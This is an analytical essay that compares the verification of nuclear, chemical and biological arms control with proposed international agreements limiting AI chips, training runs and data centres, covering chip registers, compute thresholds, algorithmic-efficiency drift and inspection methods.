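Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look alike, are developed in the same way and are deployed in similar places, and on how fast one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because no merchant ship has its guns and armour, while a uranium enrichment plant is hard to distinguish. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are harder to tell apart.

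Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much inspectors learn about things the agreement does not cover. Inspectors learn little about a country's tanks by visiting a nuclear plant, but they may learn about many other aircraft and products by visiting a drone factory. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

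Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 weapons and weapon platforms that, by their judgment, states have used since the industrial revolution. The scores of five changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Military use easy to tell apart | Integration | Episodes | Predicted result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | Agreements come most easily | Agreements in both |
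| No | Low | 6 | Agreements need close inspection or a narrow scope | Agreements in three, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| Yes | High | 16 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | Agreements in all 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries |
| No | High | 5 | Almost no agreements | One, the Biological Weapons Convention |

They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, five were neutral and one gave moderate support. None counted against it.

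This score probably overstates the evidence. The same two people built the theory and judged the cases, and some of the predictions are loose. For indistinguishable technology with few uses, they expect that governments may or may not find a workable form of inspection, so the NPT and a failed 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers both count as strong support. They also count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty has limited them, though governments probably had little reason to want one. They left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of the count, partly because governments had little reason to limit them, although the appendix gives both the same scores as motor vehicles.

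The cases in which a technology's scores changed are more convincing. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its long-range missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted inspections of both before it would agree to a freeze. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

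Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as spacecraft became able to do more. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, when spacecraft did few things and American analysts thought an orbiting bomb would be very hard to hide. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections close enough to help would expose sensitive American systems.

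### Enough access to catch cheating, not enough to help an attacker

Joint work by Andrew Coe and Vaynman turns this tension into a model. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, imagine one state that might arm in secret and another that tries to catch it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state keeps its promise if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

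Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the total the two parties save by keeping the deal, G is what the cheater gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 22% of attempts if successful cheating is worth 40, and at least 67% if it is worth 80. A few hidden bombs would change the balance of power less under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under a limit of zero, so Coe and Vaynman expect the higher limit to need less monitoring.

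If a state's own satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough to deter it, the other side does not have to admit inspectors. Otherwise the agreement needs inspectors, who also learn things that would help their government in a war. If they learn enough, that government would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement that relies on inspectors is possible only if they can see enough to deter cheating without learning enough to make an attack worthwhile.

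The trade-off helps to explain why negotiators focused on nuclear material. A ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium covers a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning the material into weapons would have to cover a small, quick activity that a state could carry out at any military base and pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would need to see far more of the country's defences to be equally sure that the state was complying.

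Iraq after the 1991 war is their starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

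In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections exposed no other secrets, however tempting it was to cheat, because close enough monitoring would catch any attempt at once. This depends on the other government responding when it learns of a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids confronting violators and stays in agreements that the other side has abandoned. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but did not leave until 2019.

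Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT, while Vaynman and Volpe credit missiles that no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes were probably necessary. Sharper photographs of a launch pad used for both missiles and space rockets would not have shown whether a rocket carried a cosmonaut or a warhead, and silos helped verification only if the other country could photograph them.

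### Whether the object or the politics did the work

Treaties might also succeed because governments want them to, regardless of what the treaties count. The National Institute for Public Policy, following the strategist Colin Gray, takes the strongest form of this view and doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider essential to their aims. Vaynman is less pessimistic, arguing in a 2026 book that a new leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes adversaries willing to sign. Adversaries that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive checks.

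One way to separate the two explanations is to compare how the same governments negotiated over different objects at the same time. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft and land forces, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could fill out an army. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had, which would have worried its ally France and encouraged its enemies.

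In June 1979 Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II while their governments' talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. In December 1987 the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which had unusually close inspections, while a new round of anti-satellite talks was failing. Relations between the two governments cannot explain why one set of talks succeeded and the other failed, since they took place at the same time. The nature of the weapons explains it better, although the United States may also have valued the shuttle too much to give it up for any treaty.

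The opposite test is to keep the object the same and see whether verification changes. It often does:

- Russian missiles were the same in 2023 as in 2019, but the inspectors who used to count their warheads were no longer allowed in.
- Uranium did not change in 1991, but governments gave the IAEA wider powers after the discoveries in Iraq.
- In the INF talks of 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and Moscow refused. By 1987 they had agreed on inspections of the same missiles.

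Both explanations apply to the INF case, where a new technique reduced what inspections would reveal and a change of leadership made Moscow less worried about what they revealed. American officials turned against their own proposal when they pictured Soviet inspectors in American factories, so they designed the narrower checks at the factory gate, with a sensor that did not show how the permitted missiles worked. On the Soviet side, Coe and Vaynman report, political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

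Politics decides whether inspectors get in, but the object being counted affects how much can be verified without them. American satellites could still find Russian silos and submarines after 2023, whereas the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium altogether after the country was attacked in 2025.

The difficulty of verification in Germany after the First World War is hard to explain by politics alone. As a defeated country, Germany had to admit Allied inspectors, so consent was hardly an obstacle. According to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, inspectors still struggled to tell war machinery from ordinary machinery because many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The Allies left much of the equipment in place so that Germany could pay reparations, and inspectors had to keep returning without warning.

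Existing treaties are also a biased sample. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on weapons they can monitor well enough, and earlier negotiators seem to have done the same. They also had other aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the ABM Treaty. An object may therefore be missing from treaties because nobody could check it or because one side was ahead.

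### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has no counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW, and no routine inspections. The negotiators left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection.

Biological agents lack nearly every property that helps inspectors elsewhere. They are microscopic, and a laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine grows the same organisms, with much the same equipment, as one that intends to spread it. Measuring every flask in a country would also reveal almost nothing, because a thief needs to take only a trace, which, unlike plutonium, can be grown into more. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, so a milligram could become a kilogram if the nutrients lasted.

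The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but kept a large weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the real cause only in 1992. The treaty gave other members no right to send inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such problems.

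They have more trouble explaining why chemical weapons turned out differently from biological weapons. Both technologies get the same scores in their data, with military and civilian work hard to tell apart, few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet only the chemical treaty, the CWC, has inspectors. They argue that this is because the chemical industry was mature by the 1990s, had few secrets left to lose and was used to government inspectors, whereas biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. This is plausible, but it means that nobody could have predicted the result from the two scales alone.

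Their explanation also fits the later history better than it fits the original treaty. The convention was signed in 1972, a year before scientists developed the main techniques for genetic engineering, so there was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect. The Soviet refusal of inspections and an American belief that the weapons were of little use to anyone better explain why the convention lacked checks. The industry's objections mattered later, when negotiators tried to add a verification protocol, an effort that collapsed in the early 2000s. By then equipment suitable for weapons work had spread to almost every part of the world.

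### Which properties recur

In the cases where verification worked, cheating on a scale that mattered usually took longer than detecting it. Battleships and silos are slow to build. Negotiators can also make cheating take longer, as they did in the 2015 deal with Iran by limiting the stock of enriched uranium as well as the centrifuges.

The successful checks also revealed little beyond whether a party was complying, as with covered re-entry vehicles under New START and managed access under the CWC. Such methods work best when both sides start from a total that outsiders can test, such as a satellite count or a list of bases, and no such total exists for stored warheads.

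Visibility from space made SALT possible without inspectors, but it was not essential to verification. Deployed warheads and nuclear material could be verified without it because governments let inspectors in. Violations were easier to recognise when an object had no civilian use, but that did not give inspectors access to warhead stores.

Whether a danger requires an object has little effect on how easily inspectors can check that object, but it does affect whether a verified treaty is worth having. The SALT limits on silos were easy to check, but they did not stop the growth in warheads.

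## AI chips compared with uranium, centrifuges and launchers

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and proposals to limit AI often treat these chips as the equivalent of uranium. Chips, like bomb material, are hard to obtain and necessary for what people fear, so outsiders could watch the chips instead of guessing at their owners' intentions. Baker also noted that verified accounts could help with both chips and bomb material. But uranium is often a powder or a gas, and reactors use it up. A chip is a separate item with a serial number, so it can be counted like a missile, and its owner can use it repeatedly, like a centrifuge.

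| Property | Uranium and plutonium | Centrifuges | Missile silos | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Often powder, liquid or gas | Separate machines | Fixed structures | Separate items with serial numbers |
| What a count shows | How much material there is | What the machines could enrich, not what they have | How many missiles could be ready to fire | What the chips could compute, not what they have |
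| Who makes them | Mines and plants in many countries | State programmes, sometimes in secret | Governments with long-range missiles | Very few firms |
| Visible to satellites | No | No | Yes | Only in large data centres |
| Traces for inspectors to swab | Yes | Yes, uranium dust | None needed | None |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel | Reactor fuel | None | Very wide |

Inspectors can count chips exactly, as they can sealed fuel assemblies, so any missing chip needs an explanation. They could also use the IAEA's sampling formula to decide how many chips to test. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and its owner has secretly replaced 100 of them with dummies. Inspectors would have to test about 230 chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If the owner had replaced only 16, they would have to test about 1,340.

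Inspectors would need to test the chips, because labels are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server company Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Spotting a dummy chip is easier than spotting a dummy warhead, because an inspector can ask the owner to run a calculation on the chip, and the performance of a commercial chip is not secret.

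Avellar and Grunewald also suggest two checks that need fewer visits. An exporter could ask a customer to send back particular chips at short notice, or a trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. The timing check works only once the chip is installed, so it would not catch smugglers who divert chips from a warehouse.

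### How much computing a set of chips can do

As with the separative work of centrifuges, the output of a set of chips depends on how many there are, how fast they are and how long they run:

Computing done = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The result is a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that its owner achieves in practice. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers.

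Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use this arithmetic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to decide which groups of chips a treaty should cover. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would require states to get approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and would prohibit runs above 10²⁴. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

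Sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The drafters chose 16 partly because a small group of chips outside the system could reach the lower threshold but would take impractically long to reach the upper one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

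If the world had 20 million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors accounted for 99.5% of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Under the same assumptions, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. An error of 0.5% would be respectable in nuclear accounting, but Scher and colleagues point out that the risk from chips depends on the absolute number left unmonitored, not their share of the total.

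The three-hour figure is optimistic, because few operators could keep so many chips working together at half speed, and 16-bit arithmetic would double the time. The chips would also have to be connected. If smugglers had scattered them in 6,250 groups of 16, each group would still need two years. Uranium is easier to combine, because someone who steals a little from every can in a store can melt it all together. Secret chips are therefore most dangerous when they are in one place, which is also when they are easiest to find. This protection would weaken if engineers learned to train large models over slow connections between distant sites.

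### A register of chips

The draft covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together on the same task. A separate limit on memory is meant to stop people from training a model across several smaller sets. Each member would have to keep its covered sets in declared sites that inspectors could visit.

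Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would give a new international body a register of these chips. It would list their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction, much as START counted a silo until crews had eliminated it. Companies could still own their chips, but those with small sets might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

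The draft also covers new chips, which inspectors would follow from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but transfers of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the United States and China, the first members of the governing council. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build a stockpile and then withdraw.

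Chips are most comparable to nuclear material in their production, which a few companies dominate. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. American inspectors monitored the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk, and with a similar arrangement at a few chip and memory plants, inspectors would detect most new chips. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access there too.

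Chips become harder to follow once they are sold. Avellar and Grunewald describe a chain from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. The American export office knows how many chips companies have shipped to a buyer but generally not how many the buyer still has. Tracking each new chip until someone installs it would provide this missing information, but only for chips made after the agreement began.

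### The chips nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of checking a chip agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop the misuse of chips they already monitor, keep new chips from escaping monitoring and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight sets of proposals they compared gave most attention to the first task. They argue that finding undeclared chips is the task that fails first as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. Monitored chips can still be switched off, and there are few chip factories, but a smaller hidden site is harder to tell from other buildings.

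The cited figures for existing chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its catalogue of large data centres covered sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to owners in China, and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

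The 15% does not measure how well a treaty's inspectors would do, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and used public sources. Inspectors with sales records and a right of entry could find many more. But they could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, ten times as many as in the three-hour example. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

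The table combines their timetable for registering sets of chips with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how sites of each size look from outside.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A power demand of about 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Cooling towers too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
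| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None, as it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The timetable resembles the IAEA's timeliness goals. For sets of every size except the largest, authorities would register the chips at about the time the chips could first have reached 10²⁴ FLOP. But the draft requires a complete register after 120 days, which looks unrealistic for the smallest sets, since the timetable allows two years to track them down.

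The evidence on detection is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on one test of software that finds data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample that used more than 10 MW, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, but a government could also do more to disguise a site it wanted to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect violations and possible ways to evade them, including building underground, pumping waste heat into a lake or the sea, and using older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

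Even without concealment, including smaller sites greatly increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW. The IAEA has to verify material at about 1,400 facilities and other locations, so checking the largest data centres would involve a similar number of sites or fewer. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the power used by roughly 100 H100s. That is up to about 20 times the IAEA's number, although many of them do no AI work and the draft would move small sets of chips into fewer sites.

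If inspectors tracked chip production properly, they would have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. Hidden chips would also lose their value, because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, whereas a secret store of plutonium lasts for millennia.

### Baker's argument from 2023 and what has changed

In 2023 Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than those nuclear arms control had managed. He was considering a narrow treaty on very large training runs, and he assumed that manufacturers would build verification features into the most advanced chips, such as an activity log that would reveal tampering.

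He then took the main objections that states had raised in nuclear negotiations and asked whether they would be worse for AI:

- **Secrecy.** Chip owners would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all countries had told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and Washington and Moscow had given each other the locations of their missile bases.
- **Cost.** By a rough calculation, inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, provided that ordinary consumer chips did not offer a way round the rules.
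- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones, so governments could begin with a limited system and extend it when they had the chance.

Baker's argument depended on two preparations. Engineers had to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments had to set up a first, incomplete system. Baker also listed differences between nuclear arms control and AI. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do before they negotiated, and nuclear inspectors had never needed to check what a computer was doing.

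Technical preparation has been slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that building checks into chips that could withstand a capable state afraid of being caught would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors and cameras inside data centres, and requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity nobody can verify. Political preparation looks easier. Avellar and Grunewald think the American export office, exporters or private auditors could introduce their proposed checks within about a year, and that these could later help monitor an international agreement. But their checks are meant to make smuggling more expensive, which is a much lower standard than stopping a determined government.

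Baker's precedent for revealing locations has also become weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union could share the locations of their bases because each could retaliate if attacked. Scher and colleagues favor concentrating chips in declared sites partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement. After the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites in 2025, a country that can't retaliate has more reason to refuse to declare its sites.

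Baker's conclusion still seems sound for chips that a government declares, since the checks would resemble those on fuel assemblies and missiles. For hidden chips, the nuclear record was already less encouraging, and inspectors would also lack one of their best tools, swabbing for uranium dust, which Baker noted has no obvious equivalent in AI.

### A threshold that moves

A country needs about as much plutonium for a simple bomb today as it did in 1945, but the amount of computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third each year. At that rate, sixteen H100s that now need two years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run would need 81 days two years from now and nine days four years from now. The same trend would more than offset the ageing of a hidden stock of chips. After three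 years, 100,000 chips could do what 2.7 million can do now, and if half of them had failed, the rest could still do what 1.35 million can do now.

Progress may also come in jumps. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump.

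One response is to lower the limits as methods improve. The head of the draft's technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to the change. But to keep the same protection, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after a year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Authorities would then be looking for single chips, far below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become very hard.

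The other reply is to slow the research itself. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training. Inspectors would have nothing to count, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Many people who would accept limits on chips would probably reject limits on research. Without limits on research, a register of chips offers only a few years of protection, which could still be worth having if governments used the time.

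Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring large training runs can still give other countries warning, because the runs are visible industrial events, even if they are an imperfect measure of what the finished model can do. He adds that newer models can gain abilities by doing more computing when people use them, without another training run. This weakens a limit on training more than a limit on chips, because the extra computing also needs chips.

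### Chips in ordinary businesses

AI chips also have far more ordinary uses than centrifuges do. Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies by distinguishability and integration, and semiconductors fall in the group for which states almost never reach agreements.

Daley applies the same two scales to large computing clusters and places them between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial site that draws a lot of power and depends on a few suppliers, so it is easier to monitor than a laboratory. But the same cluster may be used for commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

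A treaty could avoid part of this problem by limiting the size of training runs, whoever carries them out. Inspectors would not then have to decide whether a run was military, just as New START's inspectors did not have to establish whether a re-entry vehicle was nuclear. They would still have to distinguish training a model from using one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still allow the use of finished models, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections. The CWC's limit on the size of reaction vessels for nerve agents works in a similar way. Most AI chips are in relatively few large sites, so most businesses that use AI would never be inspected.

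The harder problem is that inspections could reveal sensitive information. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley warns that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The draft allows lighter access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but other members may see this as unfair, and less access leaves more doubt about compliance. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which would increase the fear of spying.

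Under New START, the inspected side solved this problem by covering its re-entry vehicles. Daley wants a similar system for computing, one that reports compliance and lets the inspected side see exactly what else it has disclosed. Researchers have tested ways to limit these extra disclosures in six small verification tasks, but it is still unknown whether the methods would work against a determined state.

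## Training runs, data centres and AI models compared with the older objects

An agreement could regulate what companies do with chips instead of counting the chips. Negotiators could limit training runs (the computations that set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds), inspect data centres, restrict finished models, or control the techniques for making them. Each option only loosely resembles something in an older treaty.

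### Training runs and nuclear tests

A training run is an activity with a measurable size, like a nuclear test. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, which hindered work on larger warheads. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for the training limits in their draft agreement, which would require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. The draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins.

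Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the owner would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, to stop owners from lowering the total by using less precise arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers know roughly how much computing they plan to use, so the draft uses training compute, measured in FLOP, as a stand-in for ability. The ban starts slightly below the amount used to train strong 2025 models such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

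The test ban was easier to check in one respect, because foreign seismographs can record an underground explosion. But the two governments argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, partly because the rock at the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than American analysts had assumed. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on measurements at the test sites. A training run sends out no signal that reveals its size, so inspectors would need information from inside the data centre from the start.

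A developer can also divide the work in ways that a bomb designer cannot. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a training limit, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tune a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reuse parts of existing models
- enlarge a model after its first training run
- do more computing when the model is in use

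The draft counts any process that changes a model's parameters as training, so it covers part of this but not the last method, which leaves the parameters unchanged. According to *Beyond Training*, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts at each answer. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model were dangerous enough in use, an agreement would also have to control its use, with more intrusive checks. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously that dangerous, but models have improved since.

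The most serious objection is that the relation between computing and capability changes. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as in 1974, while the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability, which is the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest is sixtyfold. At the lowest rate, a run of 10²² FLOP could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs a little over four years from now, and at the highest rate, less than 14 months from now. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves undeclared could do a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

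There are two partial replies to this objection. First, researchers need computing to test new methods, so limits on computing may also slow the drift, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Second, better methods may help small runs less than large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses evidence for this from Gundlach and colleagues, and illustrates it with an extreme model in which better methods stop helping once they outgrow the available computing. In that model, with 10 units of computing, raising the quality of the methods from 2 to 10 would raise ability from 20 to 100, but raising it further to 50 would add nothing.

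This would help a treaty, but the same paper offers another explanation. Developers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A treaty that capped the size of runs would give them a strong reason to improve small ones, so it seems unwise to assume the drift will stop by itself.

A treaty body could instead measure the drift. Under the draft, inspectors could test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and use the results to adjust the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an expert panel regularly revises the limits. Capability tests would help set the FLOP limit but not replace it, because no set of tests can cover every risk.

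Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would not limit the size of training runs but would declare large ones in advance and let each other monitor them. This is closer to New START's notifications than to a test limit. It would reduce surprises, and the drift would matter less because neither side would rely on the threshold to keep models weak. But a government that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

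Even this agreement would require a decision on how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

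### Data centres and declared plants

Under the draft, a data centre would resemble a declared chemical plant. Its owner would carry on lawful business while inspectors checked that nobody was using the site for anything else. Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that the building and chips were there, as they can at a chemical plant, but would find it harder to establish what the equipment had been used for.

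Chemical inspectors can use the residues, waste and purchase records that a process leaves behind, but a chip keeps no lasting trace of its past calculations. A prohibited training run produces only a file, which the owner can send elsewhere. The draft therefore calls for continuous checks on how owners use their chips, whereas a typical chemical plant can go decades between inspections. An enrichment plant under the 2015 Iran deal is a closer comparison, because instruments there measured the uranium while the machines were running.

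*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to being usable. The table applies some of these ratings to the questions inspectors would ask.

| Question | Nearest older check | Method at a data centre | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Counting fuel assemblies | Site inspection | Usable now |
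| Is the site busy? | None | Power readings | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Is it training a model? | Looking for signs of undeclared production | Software that classifies the work | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| How much computing did it do? | Instruments on enrichment pipes | Tamper-resistant counters on the chips | Needs research |
| Did the run match its declaration? | Surprise checks of operators' declarations | Replaying saved parts of the run | Needs research |

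Power readings can show that a site is running a heavy computing load but not what the computation is for. Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average, and a climate simulation could use as much. Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise false alarms.

Classification software does better, and in one set of tests it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. But nobody has tested it systematically against an owner who disguises the work. False alarms could also be a problem. If a site ran 1,000 jobs, ten of them training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Inspectors would need another way to tell them apart.

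Counters built into the chips would be the most direct method. Nvidia's H100 already has some, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. He concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He also argues that inspectors need only hardware that shows when someone has tried to break into it, as the IAEA's seals do, not hardware that nobody can break into.

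For now, it may be better to combine several weaker checks, as inspectors do at plutonium plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of checks, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some that rely on people. The methods include tapping network cables, using analogue sensors to estimate how much computing takes place, protecting whistleblowers and re-running part of the declared work.

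Re-running a sample of a data centre's work resembles the IAEA's surprise checks at fuel plants. Suppose a data centre divides a month's computing into 1,000 equal parts and falsely declares 100 of them to hide a prohibited run. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would have to re-run 23 parts for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the falsely declared ones. If the run had used only 20 parts, they would need to re-run 109.

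This assumes that an honest re-run gives the same result as the original, but it may not, because chips can round numbers differently when they do the same calculation in a different order. Inspectors, or a machine that both sides trust, would also need the model and the data. The draft goes further than the CWC, which does not require chemical companies to declare their manufacturing processes. An AI company planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show officials its code and data, which may be its most valuable secrets. Officials would see them under supervision and could not take storage devices away. Daley warns that a government must also consider what a rival could learn later by analysing the collected records with better AI.

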